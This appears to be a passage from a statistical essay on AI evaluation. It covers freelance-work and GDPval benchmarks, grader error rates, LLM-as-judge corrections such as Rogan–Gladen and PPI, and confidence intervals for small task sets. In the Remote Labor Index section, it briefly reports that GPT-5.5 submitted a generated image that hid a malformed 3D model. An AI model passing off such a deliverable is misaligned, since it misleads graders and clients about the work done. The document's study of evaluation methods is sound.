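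The researchers checked whether maintainers became harsher or more lenient as they saw more solutions to the same problem. The chance of acceptance rose by 1.6 percentage points per round, which was not statistically significant. But the standard error was 3.7 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 6 points to a rise of 9 per round (own arithmetic).

Because some rejected changes were near misses, a further test counts a change as successful if maintainers put it at 80 percent progress or more. The human baseline is then about 85 percent, so the correction is smaller and the result depends less on how the rejections are interpreted. The unadjusted gap to the test scores is 23.8 points, and dividing the AI success rate by 85 percent narrows it to about 18 (own arithmetic). A substantial gap therefore remains even after setting aside most of the maintainers' fussiness.

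### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) applied an accept-or-reject standard to freelance work such as architectural plans, animated videos, 3D models and sound effects. The benchmark has 240 projects, most of them from freelancers on the platform Upwork. The projects took professionals 28.9 hours on average, with a median of 11.5 hours, and cost over $140,000 in total.

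Graders read the client's brief, look at the professional's deliverable, and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's deliverable as being at least as good. Three graders judge independently, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the majority says yes. They have up to 20 minutes and took 11.4 on average, compared with over an hour in GDPval, partly because they can stop once they find a flaw that makes the work unusable. Jones (2025) reported a panel of 40 judges in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*.

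At launch in October 2025, the AI agent Manus had the highest automation rate, at 2.5 percent, which is 6 projects out of 240. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 5 each, GPT-5 completed 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 2. By July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent on the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. (The first reports gave 16.1 percent. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, graders had judged only 218 projects before the US government restricted access to the model.)

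The top score has since risen much further. *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), an article on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen, gives the leaderboard of 10 November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 41.3 percent, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 21.3 percent and GPT-6 Astra with 20.8 percent.

Some of the rise since launch comes from more favourable test conditions for the AIs. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the models it tested in 2026 had up to 24 hours per project, over 30 professional applications and a second AI that criticised drafts. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, compared with $30 at launch.

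### False acceptances when almost everything fails

When nearly all deliverables are bad, graders have hundreds of chances to accept one wrongly and only a few to reject a good one. Suppose they accept 90 percent of good work and just 2 percent of bad work (own arithmetic, in percent):

| Truly acceptable | Observed rate | Accepted work that is really bad |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 | 69 |
| 2.5 | 4.2 | 46 |
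| 15 | 15.2 | 11 |
| 40 | 37.2 | 3 |

An AI with a true success rate of 1 percent would score almost 3 percent, and over two thirds of its recorded successes would be grading errors. If its true rate were 40 percent, the same graders would make it look slightly worse than it is, because they would wrongly reject more deliverables than they wrongly accepted.

Majority voting removes most false acceptances if graders err independently. If each grader accepted 5 percent of bad deliverables, one grader would accept about 12 of 240, while a majority of three would accept fewer than 2 (own arithmetic). Voting doesn't help with a fault that most graders miss. For one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator instead of from its own 3D model, which was badly malformed. Three graders who looked only at the picture might all have accepted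 it.

Mazeika and colleagues therefore audited every AI deliverable that graders had accepted, which was feasible because there were so few. If the audit caught all the false acceptances, f is effectively zero and the remaining errors can only make the AIs look worse. By contrast, OpenAI's re-review of GPT-5's losses could only have raised the AI's score. Auditing Fable 5.2 would mean checking about 99 deliverables. Scale Labs, which runs the grading, describes the majority vote on its leaderboard page but doesn't mention an audit.

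The check for wrongly rejected work was much weaker. Two of the researchers re-examined comparisons from 50 random projects and found no cases where graders had wrongly rejected the AI's work. They report a false negative rate of at most 5.8 percent, with 95 percent confidence. A false negative rate usually means the share of good work that graders reject, which is 1 − s. But at an automation rate of about 2 percent, only about one of 50 random deliverables would be good, which is far too few to estimate s.

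The check does put an upper limit on wrong rejections as a share of all comparisons. If graders wrongly rejected 5.8 percent of Manus's deliverables, its true automation rate would be about 8 percent, more than three times its score (own arithmetic). Nothing suggests that this happened, but 50 comparisons can't rule it out.

An automated grader built by the Center for AI Safety shows how much false acceptances can distort results. The Center adjusted the grader's strictness until it accepted about 3 percent of the deliverables from four earlier AIs, matching the human graders' 3.3 percent. The grader then accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's deliverables, while humans accepted 6.25 percent. If the human verdicts are correct, the grader wrongly accepted at most about 3 percent of the earlier AIs' bad work but at least 12 percent of GPT-5.5's (own arithmetic). The newer model's failures were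 harder to spot, so the error rate measured on older models did not apply to it.

### What 94.4 percent agreement means

The Remote Labor Index graders agreed with each other 94.4 percent of the time, compared with 70.8 percent in GDPval, but agreeing is easy when almost all the work fails. The six AIs in the original results averaged an automation rate of about 1.75 percent. Two graders who each accepted 1.75 percent of deliverables at random would agree 96.6 percent of the time (own arithmetic), more often than the real graders did.

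This means that individual graders accepted more deliverables than the majority did, not that the real graders were worse than random. If two graders disagreed 5.6 percent of the time, the three verdicts on a deliverable were split in 8.4 percent of cases. Since the majority accepted only about 1.75 percent of deliverables, in most of these splits one grader must have accepted the work while the other two rejected it. Individual graders would then have accepted between 3.4 and 4.6 percent of deliverables, so the automation rate would have been at least about twice as high if a single grader had decided each case.

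With those acceptance rates, chance agreement is between 91 and 94 percent, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for it, is between 0.14 and 0.36. The equivalent for GDPval is about 0.29. The large difference in raw agreement is therefore no evidence that the Remote Labor Index had more reliable graders. (All own arithmetic. It assumes three verdicts on every deliverable, few changes from the audit, and that the 94.4 percent is the share of grader pairs with the same accept-or-reject verdict. If it also counted disagreements about whether acceptable work was equal or superior to the professional's, there were fewer splits over acceptance.)

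Mazeika and colleagues compare grader agreement with chance only for a separate rating, in which graders chose between two AIs' deliverables or called them equal. The graders agreed 56.9 percent of the time, compared with 33.0 percent expected by chance.

They also expected agreement on the automation rate to fall as AI deliverables became more complex. In July 2026, Scale Labs was still reporting 94.4 percent agreement. At Fable 5.2's automation rate of 41.3 percent, graders would agree by chance on only 52 percent of deliverables. If they actually agreed on 80 percent, kappa would be 0.59 (own arithmetic), which would be better evidence of reliable grading than 94.4 percent agreement was at launch.

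### Differences from GDPval that noise cannot explain

GPT-5 matched or beat professionals in 39.0 percent of GDPval comparisons but completed only 1.7 percent of the Remote Labor Index projects. Grader noise cannot explain a gap that large.

If GPT-5 really did acceptable work on 39 percent of the freelance projects, graders would have had to reject about 96 percent of its good deliverables to bring its acceptance rate down to 1.7 percent (own arithmetic, with f at zero). If they had treated the other AIs similarly, the check of 50 projects should have found well over a dozen wrong rejections, but it found none.

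Suppose instead that GPT-5's true win rate on GDPval were only 1.7 percent. For noise to raise that to 39.0 percent, graders would have needed a flip rate of about 39 percent, and they would then have agreed with each other only 53 percent of the time (own arithmetic, without ties), but they actually agreed 70.8 percent of the time. The gap between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index is even wider for GPT-5.2, which scored about 32 points higher than GPT-5 on GDPval but less than 1 point higher on the Remote Labor Index.

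The kind of work is a better explanation. Much of GDPval consists of documents, slides and spreadsheets, while the freelance projects often require 3D modelling, video editing or technical drawing. Mazeika and colleagues also left out content writing because AIs could already do many of those projects. Project length seems to matter less. The Center for AI Safety found that AIs succeeded about as often on freelance projects that took professionals a long time as on short ones, although their win rates in GDPval fell as tasks got longer.

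Neither benchmark covers everything a professional does. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for Epoch AI, describes the tasks in both as well defined and relatively self-contained, so high scores would not imply that AIs could take over whole professions.

The graders also had different information. In GDPval they didn't know which deliverable came from the AI. In the Remote Labor Index they knew which one was the professional's reference, and their training covered typical AI failures such as unreadable text in images. This may have made them better at finding real faults, or it may have systematically biased them toward rejecting AI work that they would have accepted from a freelancer.

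Showing graders a second freelancer's deliverable in place of the AI's would help measure this bias and supply the human baseline that the Remote Labor Index lacks. Graders might well reject some of the freelancers' work, as the maintainers rejected some of the merged code. If they accepted 68 percent of it, Fable 5.2's 41.3 percent would be about 61 percent of the human rate (own arithmetic, borrowing the maintainers' figure for illustration).

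## Correcting automated judges with a sample of trusted labels

Correcting a win rate properly requires knowing how often the grader errs when the AI deserves to win and how often it errs when the AI deserves to lose. The GDPval, METR and Remote Labor Index studies relied on human graders, and none of them measured both error rates well. These rates are easier to measure when the judge is an AI model. The model grades every comparison cheaply, experts grade a sample of the same comparisons, and the disagreements show how often the model errs and in whose favour. Much of the evidence on whether corrections work therefore comes from automated judging. Most correction methods of this kind treat the experts' verdicts, called labels, as correct.

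### Separate error rates for wins and losses

Applied to win rates, the accept-or-reject correction is

w = (p − h)/(1 − a − h)

where p is the AI's win rate according to the judge and w its true win rate. The probability that the judge denies the AI a deserved win is a, and the probability that it grants an undeserved one is h. Statisticians call the formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, because Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen used it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes it for AI judges, with a confidence interval and a way of collecting labels that makes the interval shorter. The denominator is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. The method assumes that the judge does better than guessing, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026)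 points out.

Suppose an AI's deliverables are better than the professional's on 450 of 1,000 tasks. One judge makes both kinds of error 20 percent of the time. Another likes the AI's style, so it denies only 10 percent of deserved wins but grants 30 percent of undeserved ones (own arithmetic, with errors occurring exactly as often as expected):

| | Equal errors | Unequal errors |
|---|---|---|
| Deserved wins the judge recognises | 360 | 405 |
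| Undeserved wins the judge grants | 110 | 165 |
| Observed win rate | 47% | 57% |
| Corrected with the right error rates | 45% | 45% |

Both judges have a J of 0.6, but the judge with unequal errors gives an AI with a true win rate of 45 percent a score of 57 percent. Its errors pull win rates toward 75 percent instead of toward parity at 50 percent. An AI with a true win rate of 60 percent would score 66 percent, so its lead would look larger than it is.

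Correcting with the wrong error rates can make an estimate less accurate than leaving it uncorrected. The judge with unequal errors is wrong on 21 percent of the 1,000 tasks. If evaluators knew only that figure and used it as the flip rate for both wins and losses, they would change the measured win rate from 57 percent to 62 percent, when the true rate is 45 percent (own arithmetic).

The error rates are also only estimates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a classifier to find the similar ones among 65,704 pairs of items from different reviewers of scientific papers. On labelled pairs, the classifier recognised 61 of 70 similar ones and wrongly flagged 3 of 94 others, a false alarm rate of 3.2 percent. The formula would give a negative share of similar pairs if the classifier flagged fewer than 3.2 percent of the full set, and the researchers replaced negative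 values with zero.

If the classifier flagged 10 percent of the pairs, the corrected share would be 8 percent. But 3 false alarms in 94 are consistent with an actual false alarm rate of 0.7 to 9 percent, which would put the corrected share between about 1 and 11 percent (own arithmetic). The researchers accounted for this uncertainty by resampling the papers and the two error rates 10,000 times. The resampling still assumes that the error rates are constant across all 65,704 pairs, which they list as a limitation.

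### Bayesian calibration of win rates

In 2024, Gao and colleagues gave an early account of the problem for AI judges and proposed two solutions. Both treat the judge's accuracy as uncertain instead of fixing it at a single number.

The first, Bayesian Win Rate Sampling, starts with the observed win rate from AI judges that grade every pair of texts. People label some of the pairs. The researchers count how often each judge was right, separately for pairs where people preferred the first system's text and pairs where they preferred the second's. They then draw a plausible value for each accuracy rate and for the observed win rate. If a judge was right 18 times out of 20, for example, most draws for its accuracy fall between 70 and 97 percent. They put each set of draws into the Rogan–Gladen formula. After 10,000 draws per judge, they pool the results and report either the mean or the mode,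 which is the most likely value.

The second solution, Bayesian Dawid–Skene, can work without human labels. It builds on a 1979 model by Dawid and Skene for combining labels from annotators of unknown accuracy. The method treats the right verdict on each pair, the true win rate and each judge's two accuracy rates as unknowns. It samples combinations of values for them, favouring those that make the judges' actual verdicts likely. A judge that usually agrees with the others is estimated to be more accurate, so its verdicts get more weight when the judges disagree. If people have labelled some pairs, the method treats their verdicts as known.

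Dawid–Skene assumes that judges make mistakes independently. But on three of the datasets, Gao and colleagues used only two AI models, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, with three prompts each. Two prompts to the same model will probably produce many of the same mistakes, and Dawid–Skene would count that agreement as evidence of accuracy.

Gao and colleagues tested the methods on six datasets with human verdicts. HANNA and OpenMEVA-MANS contain stories, SummEval contains summaries, and LLMBar, LLMEval² and MT-Bench contain answers to instructions. The last three lack the names of the systems that wrote the answers, so the researchers simulated two systems and credited one with 80 percent of the answers people preferred, which made its true win rate 80 percent.

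The table shows how far the estimates were from the human win rate on average, in percentage points:

| Dataset | Uncorrected judges | Dawid–Skene, no labels | Dawid–Skene, labels from other data | Win Rate Sampling, labels from other data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANNA | 7.9 | 13.2 | 8.1 | 9.5 |
| OpenMEVA-MANS | 6.5 | 6.5 | 3.3 | 10.2 |
| SummEval | 16.7 | 12.3 | 11.0 | 11.2 |
| LLMBar | 14.2 | 13.8 | – | – |
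| LLMEval² | 17.8 | 15.6 | – | – |
| MT-Bench | 16.2 | 18.8 | – | – |

(Corrected figures use the mode. The instruction datasets had no suitable outside labels.)

Without labels, Dawid–Skene reduced the error on three datasets, though most of it remained. It made no difference on one dataset and increased the error on two. Labels from other data improved Dawid–Skene on all three datasets where the researchers could try them, but on HANNA the uncorrected judges still had slightly less error.

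Labels borrowed from another pair of systems are risky because a judge's error rates depend on which systems it compares. With one prompt, Gemini agreed with people 80 percent of the time when they preferred one side's text and only 43 percent when they preferred the other's. Gao and colleagues explain that when one system is much better, a judge easily identifies its wins but tends to miss its losses. They borrowed labels from pairs with a similar observed win rate, and advise against borrowing when no such pair exists.

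Labels on the same pairs worked better. Labelling about 30 percent of the data was generally enough for the correction to beat the uncorrected judges, with one exception. But a fairer test is whether the correction beats the labels alone, since otherwise it isn't worth the trouble. If people label a random 30 of 100 pairs and the true win rate is 80 percent, counting their verdicts gives a typical error of about 5 points (own arithmetic), much less than the uncorrected judges' 14 to 18 points on the instruction datasets.

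### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, does not need separate error rates. Evaluators measure the judge's average error on a random sample and use it to correct the judge's average on all tasks:

corrected win rate = judge's win rate on all tasks + (experts' win rate − judge's win rate on the labelled tasks).

Suppose the judge with unequal errors picks the AI in 57 percent of 1,000 comparisons, and experts then grade a random 100 of them. On those 100, the judge picked the AI 58 times and the experts picked it 46 times, so the judge overstated the AI's win rate by 12 points. The corrected win rate is 57 − 12 = 45 percent. The same correction covers a bias toward the AI's style, a bias toward long documents and a failure to catch wrong numbers, because a random sample contains each problem in about the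 same proportion as the full set.

A poor judge can still add more noise than information. A refinement called PPI++ therefore starts from the experts' win rate and adds only part of the difference between the judge's two averages:

corrected win rate = experts' win rate + λ × (judge's win rate on all tasks − judge's win rate on the labelled tasks).

The weight λ is close to 1 for an excellent judge and close to 0 for a useless one, in which case the estimate relies almost entirely on the experts' count. In the example, the best weight is 0.61, so the estimate is 46 − 0.61, or about 45 percent.

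For an AI with a true win rate of 45 percent, 1,000 verdicts by this judge and 100 random expert labels, the typical 95 percent confidence intervals would be (own arithmetic, with a normal approximation and labels treated as correct):

| Method | Interval, in percent |
|---|---|
| Uncorrected judge | 54 to 60 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 32 to 58 |
| Experts' 100 verdicts alone | 35 to 55 |
| PPI | 36 to 54 |
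| PPI++ | 37 to 53 |

The uncorrected judge gives by far the narrowest interval, but that interval misses the true value. Rogan–Gladen removes the bias, but counting only the experts' verdicts would give a more precise estimate. With random labels from the same tasks, Rogan–Gladen is more precise than that count only if the squared correlation between the judge's and the experts' verdicts is above one half. For an AI at parity and a judge with equal error rates, the judge's error rate must be below about 15 percent (own arithmetic). The result agrees with *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), which, according to Fiedler, found PPI++ more efficient than Rogan–Gladen, especially with weak judges.

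### Reusing labels from another AI

Rogan–Gladen is still attractive because evaluators can reuse a judge's measured error rates. If those rates are the same for every AI, evaluators can correct the scores of all later models without paying experts for more labels. PPI++ generally needs new labels for each model.

Fiedler tested such reuse on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered the questions, and another AI, Mistral Large, judged whether each answer was right. Because the answers were known, Fiedler could compare every estimate of Gemma's lead over Qwen with the true one (in percentage points, with 95 percent intervals):

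| | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Uncorrected | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared labels | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate labels | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate labels | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, Gemma was truly ahead by 5 points, but the correction with shared labels put it 33 points behind, and the interval excluded any lead. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers (a J of 0.09) than Qwen's (0.38). When the judge's error rates differ between two AIs, a shared correction counts part of that difference as a difference in quality. It then divides by J, which magnifies the error more when J is smaller.

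Using separate labels removed the false certainty but made the Rogan–Gladen interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ got the direction right but overstated the lead by 10 points. For a judge this poor, Fiedler recommends weakening the claim instead of looking for a better formula.

Fiedler also recommends measuring J separately for each AI before sharing labels. In biology, this check would have given a clear warning. In maths, the two values of J did not differ significantly, yet the shared correction still showed Qwen ahead when the two AIs were practically tied. When two competitors are nearly equal, even a small remaining bias can make one appear better.

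Applying GDPval's 2025 agreement rate to GPT-5.4 is the same kind of reuse.

### Labels that are not a random sample

PPI's main requirement is that the labelled tasks are a random sample. Having experts label only the comparisons that look close or suspicious can skew the correction, even though those seem most worth their time. For example, if the judge is 12 points too generous overall but 25 points too generous on close comparisons, labelling only the close ones would correct its 57 percent to 32 percent instead of 45 (own arithmetic).

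*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) measures how much such choices matter and introduces evalstats, a free software package that applies PPI to small evaluations. Arawjo simulated judges that favoured one group, preferred long answers, avoided the ends of the scale or were simply noisy. In the simulations that follow, the groups were equally good, so every significant difference was a false positive. A sound test should produce one about 5 percent of the time.

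Arawjo ran nine common significance tests, each in thousands of simulated scenarios and on real verdicts by AI judges (false positives in percent, with the range across the nine tests):

| | Average | Worst scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated judges, uncorrected | 15–17 | – |
| Simulated judges, corrected with random labels | 4–5 | 10–13 |
| Simulated judges, corrected with non-random labels | 5–6 | 18–59 |
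| Real judges, uncorrected | 57–97 | – |
| Real judges, corrected with random labels | 4–6 | 8–13 |

Non-random labels appear to do little harm on average, but in the worst scenario one test reported a nonexistent difference 59 percent of the time. The worst results with random labels are not a similar warning, because chance alone would produce some high false-positive rates. Arawjo repeated each scenario 200 times, so among some 2,000 scenarios with a true false-positive rate of 5 percent, the highest observed rate would be about 11 percent (own arithmetic).

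The 57 to 97 percent for uncorrected real judges comes from a deliberately harsh set-up, in which a different AI judged each group. A study that used one judge throughout would usually do better, but one of Arawjo's examples shows that the problem can persist even in careful work. Six AI models graded 860 student essays on four topics, and Arawjo averaged their scores. Trained human raters' scores did not differ significantly between topics. The AI judges rated essays on one topic 0.15 points too high on a five-point scale and essays on another 0.06 points too low, which was enough to produce a highly significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002).

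Researchers often defend an automated judge by reporting high agreement with people, but high agreement does not rule out false positives. These judges had a weighted kappa of 0.66 against human raters on a sample of 30 essays per topic, which is conventionally considered substantial agreement. In Arawjo's simulations with scores on a scale, false positives were most common at even higher agreement, with a kappa between 0.80 and 0.90. This is probably because a judge with little random error agrees well with people, but its remaining bias is also easier to detect. With yes-or-no verdicts, higher agreement did reduce the risk, though a kappa of 0.81 could still come with 37 percent false positives.

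Arawjo repeated the corrected analysis with 300 different random samples of 30 essays per topic. The main test found a false difference in 5.0 percent of them, the expected rate. Requiring both that test and a comparison of individual topics to be significant would have produced a false finding 3.7 percent of the time, the same rate as using only the human labels. The correction therefore kept the AI judges from raising the rate of false findings, and its advantage over the labels alone has to come from greater precision.

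### What a judge adds to the experts' labels

The gain in precision depends mostly on ρ², the squared correlation between the judge's and the experts' verdicts. If experts label n of N tasks, PPI++ gives about the same precision as

n/(1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

expert labels without a judge. In the example of 1,000 comparisons, ρ² is 0.36, so 100 expert labels become worth about 149 (own arithmetic). If a comparison takes an expert an hour, as in GDPval, the judge saves about 49 hours of grading.

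Arawjo suggests aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and not using a judge below 0.2. Even at 0.4, 30 labels and 300 judged items are worth only 47 labels. These gains also assume a reliable estimate of the weight λ. With 15 to 50 labels that estimate is noisy, and ordinary PPI++ can do worse than the labels alone. The evalstats package adjusts for this, refuses to report corrected results with fewer than 15 labels and recommends at least 30 per condition. (Arawjo leaves win rates to future work, but a win rate with one verdict per task is an average of zeros and ones, so the basic formula applies.)

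Evaluators also can't use the same labels to improve the judge and to correct it. If they adjust the judge's instructions until it agrees with the experts on 30 tasks, its errors on those 30 will be smaller than on the rest, and the correction will be too small.

Crayton shows how little a correction can achieve when labels are scarce. Six AI models answered questions about films, cities and scientists that don't exist, and a scorer flagged answers that made unsupported claims about them. The scorer had a high pooled F1, but its false alarm rates ranged from 2.6 percent (1 of 38 answers) to 33.3 percent (7 of 21). A test across all six prompts did not rule out that the true rates were equal (p = 0.105).

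Crayton tried to correct the measured difference between two prompts: a neutral one that asked the model to reconsider its answer, and a "confidence" prompt that insisted that the film, city or scientist existed. In the scorer's labels, the confidence prompt raised the share of unsupported claims by 11.3 points. Crayton estimated the scorer's error rates for each prompt from 48 labelled answers and applied the Rogan–Gladen correction to each prompt separately. The corrected difference was 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7.

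That interval includes a large increase, a large decrease and no effect. For the confidence prompt, the correction relied on 5 false alarms among 28 answers. With 4 false alarms the corrected difference would have been 5.6 points, and with 6 it would have been 0.4 (own arithmetic), so changing a single label could almost erase the effect. Crayton concludes that the correction can't support a headline result.

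Labelling the target answers directly worked better. A reference rater graded all 300 matched pairs of answers and found a difference of 7.0 points, with an interval from 2.1 to 11.8. Since these labels covered every answer in the comparison, the scorer's grades added no information.

The reference rater was an AI model, Mistral Large 3, and no human checked its labels. A second AI rater disagreed with it on fewer than 5 percent of answers, but its labels gave 10.7 points for the same difference, closer to the scorer's figure than to Mistral's. Crayton's study therefore shows how imprecise a correction from 48 labels can be, but not which figure is closest to the truth.

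### When the experts make mistakes too

All of these methods correct a judge toward its reference labels. If those labels are single verdicts by experts who sometimes err, the corrected win rate is what those experts would have produced by grading everything themselves, and their noise still pulls it toward 50 percent.

Suppose an AI's deliverables are better on 30 percent of tasks, experts reverse 20 percent of verdicts at random, and the automated judge is perfect. The judge's verdicts give the AI a 30 percent win rate, but the experts' labels average 38 percent, so PPI will shift the estimate from the correct 30 percent to 38. The Rogan–Gladen formula also turns 30 percent into 38, because the perfect judge, measured against the experts' labels, appears to miss 37 percent of the AI's wins and to count 10 percent of its losses as wins (own arithmetic).

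Reusing labels can cause an error in the opposite direction. If evaluators measure the perfect judge against the same experts on an evenly matched AI, both of its error rates appear to be 20 percent. Using those rates to correct the weaker AI's 30 percent win rate gives 17 percent (own arithmetic). The judge is equally accurate on both AIs, but its apparent error rates differ because the experts' labels contain mistakes and the weaker AI's labels include more undeserved wins.

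The 38 percent figure would be right as a vote share, provided the reversals are differences in taste rather than slips. Arawjo notes that PPI doesn't require experts to agree with each other, only that the items they label be chosen at random. An evaluator who wants the task share would also need to correct for the experts' own errors, which would widen the interval. With a flip rate of 20 percent, a margin of 8 points on either side would grow to 13, even if the flip rate is known exactly (own arithmetic).

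Collecting several expert verdicts on each sampled task is safer than applying a second formula. Using the majority verdict of three experts who err independently would lower the average label in the example from 38 percent to 34 (own arithmetic). But if the experts and the judge all miss the same wrong number, their verdicts agree, and the correction doesn't remove the AI's undeserved win.

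## Confidence intervals when there are only 5, 25 or 220 tasks

Even with perfect graders, a win rate would be uncertain, because evaluators can only test an AI on a sample of tasks. GDPval's public set has 220 tasks, enough for a rough overall score. But Patwardhan and colleagues also report win rates by sector and occupation, which come from far fewer tasks. OpenAI lists five occupations in each of eight sectors and four in retail trade. With five tasks per occupation, each of those eight sectors has 25 tasks and retail trade has 20.

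### One verdict per task

The usual 95 percent confidence interval for a win rate p, measured with n independent verdicts, is

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n).

For a win rate near 50 percent, the margin of error is plus or minus 6.6 points with 220 tasks, 20 points with 25 and 44 points with 5 (own calculation). The formula relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal distribution.

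If an AI wins three of an occupation's five tasks, the formula gives an interval from 17 to 103 percent. If it wins all five, the interval runs from 100 to 100 percent, as if it were certain to win every future task.

The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, avoids both absurdities. The usual formula calculates the margin from the observed win rate. Wilson's method instead considers every possible true win rate and keeps those that would put the observed result within 1.96 standard errors. Its limits are

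(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96. Three wins in five give an interval from 23 to 88 percent, and five wins in five give 57 to 100 (own arithmetic). So an AI that wins three of five tasks might lose over three quarters of similar tasks or win almost nine tenths of them.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such formulas by simulation. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1, and for each rate simulated 200 datasets of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They counted how often each method's interval contained the true rate. Even with 100 questions, the usual 95 percent interval contained it only 92.5 percent of the time, and less often with fewer questions.

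Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the data, also missed the true rate too often. The Wilson interval performed well, as did a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all success rates as equally likely. For three wins in five, the Bayesian interval is 22 to 88 percent (own arithmetic), almost the same as Wilson's.

These simulations included many success rates near 0 and 100 percent, where the usual formula is least accurate. For an AI near 50 percent on 220 tasks, the usual formula's margin differs from Wilson's by less than a tenth of a percentage point. But when an AI almost always fails, the choice of formula matters even with more tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 2 of the Remote Labor Index's 240 projects. The usual formula gives an interval from −0.3 to 2.0 percent, and Wilson's gives 0.2 to 3.0 percent (own arithmetic).

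### Nine verdicts on the same task

GDPval has nine verdicts per task for each AI, because three experts grade each of the AI's three attempts. Verdicts on the same task are not independent, so putting all 1,980 into the formula gives a margin that is too small, at 2.2 points.

That margin is too small because the nine verdicts are not independent. If a nurse manager wrote an unusually good memo for one of the tasks, the AI will probably lose most of its nine comparisons with that memo. Those losses are mostly evidence about that memo, and only weak evidence of how the AI would do on other tasks.

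Statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect, the factor by which repeated gradings of the same tasks inflate the variance. If each task has m verdicts, and any two verdicts on the same task have a correlation of ρ, then

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

The margin grows by the square root of this factor. With nine verdicts and a correlation of 0.4, the design effect is 1 + 8 × 0.4 = 4.2, so the margin is 2.2 × √4.2, or 4.5 points. The 1,980 verdicts are then worth about 471 independent ones. For a win rate near 50 percent, the margins in points are:

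| Tasks | One verdict per task | Nine verdicts, wrongly treated as independent | Nine verdicts with a correlation of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (an occupation) | 44 | 15 | 30 |
| 25 (most sectors) | 20 | 7 | 13 |
| 220 (public set) | 6.6 | 2.2 | 4.5 |

(Own arithmetic with the usual formula, which is only a rough guide for five tasks.)

The correlation of 0.4 is an assumption, since OpenAI hasn't published the individual verdicts. It is close to the 0.42 that 70.8 percent agreement would imply for two verdicts on the same deliverable, if the AI were at parity and there were no ties. But for any given verdict, only two of the other eight on the task concern the same deliverable. The other six concern the AI's other attempts, which may be better or worse. If the correlation with those six were 0.2, the design effect would be 3.0 and the margin 3.8 points (own arithmetic).

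Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns against treating repeated answers to the same question as independent. He recommends clustered standard errors, which estimate the effect of the correlation from the data without assuming a value for ρ. For every pair of verdicts on the same task, the formula multiplies their deviations from the overall average and adds the product to the variance. When every task has nine verdicts, this is equivalent to averaging the nine into one score per task and calculating the standard error from the 220 task scores.

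Miller's examples with Anthropic models include DROP, a reading test that asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Its clustered standard error was 3.05 times the naive one, compared with 1.10 times on RACE-H, another reading test. MGSM, which has 250 maths problems that each appear in ten languages, is most like GDPval. Its clustered standard error was 1.88 times the naive one, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28 between versions of the same problem. The same correlation in GDPval would give a margin of 4.0 points (own arithmetic).

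### Sectors and occupations

Patwardhan and colleagues observe that the strongest AIs approach parity in government, retail trade and wholesale trade, while every AI has a low win rate in some other sectors. Chance alone would produce sizeable differences between sectors. If Claude Opus 4.1 were equally good in all nine sectors, with its overall win rate of 47.6 percent, I would still expect it to score about 58 percent in its best sector and about 37 percent in its worst. An AI at parity in all 44 occupations would score above 65 percent in about seven of them and below 35 percent in another seven. These figures are my own arithmetic and assume nine verdicts per task, with a correlation of 0.4 between verdicts on the same task.

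In some occupations, all seven AIs had low win rates. This is much weaker evidence than if they had lost on different tasks, because every AI faced the same five human deliverables in an occupation. If those happened to be excellent, all of the AIs would do badly. The same experts may also have graded several AIs.

A simple way to compute an interval for a sector or occupation is to divide the number of verdicts by the design effect and use the result as n in Wilson's formula. An occupation's 45 verdicts then count as about 11. If the AI wins 60 percent of the verdicts, the interval is 32 to 83 percent (own arithmetic, again with ρ at 0.4). Arawjo is stricter, and evalstats reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, which would rule out every occupation in GDPval's public set.

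Bowyer and colleagues also simulated questions that come in groups, and neither the usual intervals nor clustered ones contained the true rate often enough in small datasets. Only a Bayesian model that accounts for the groups did well at every size. For GDPval, this model would give each task its own probability that an expert prefers the AI's deliverable, and assume that these probabilities scatter around the overall win rate. It would give most weight to the combinations of overall win rate and scatter that best explain the number of wins on each task.

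### Borrowing the correlation from earlier results

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) suggests another solution for small sets. Qiu tested the design effect on GSM-Symbolic, which turns school maths questions into templates and fills them with different names and numbers. Qiu had a small AI model answer the problems, then repeatedly drew sets of 100 from the results.

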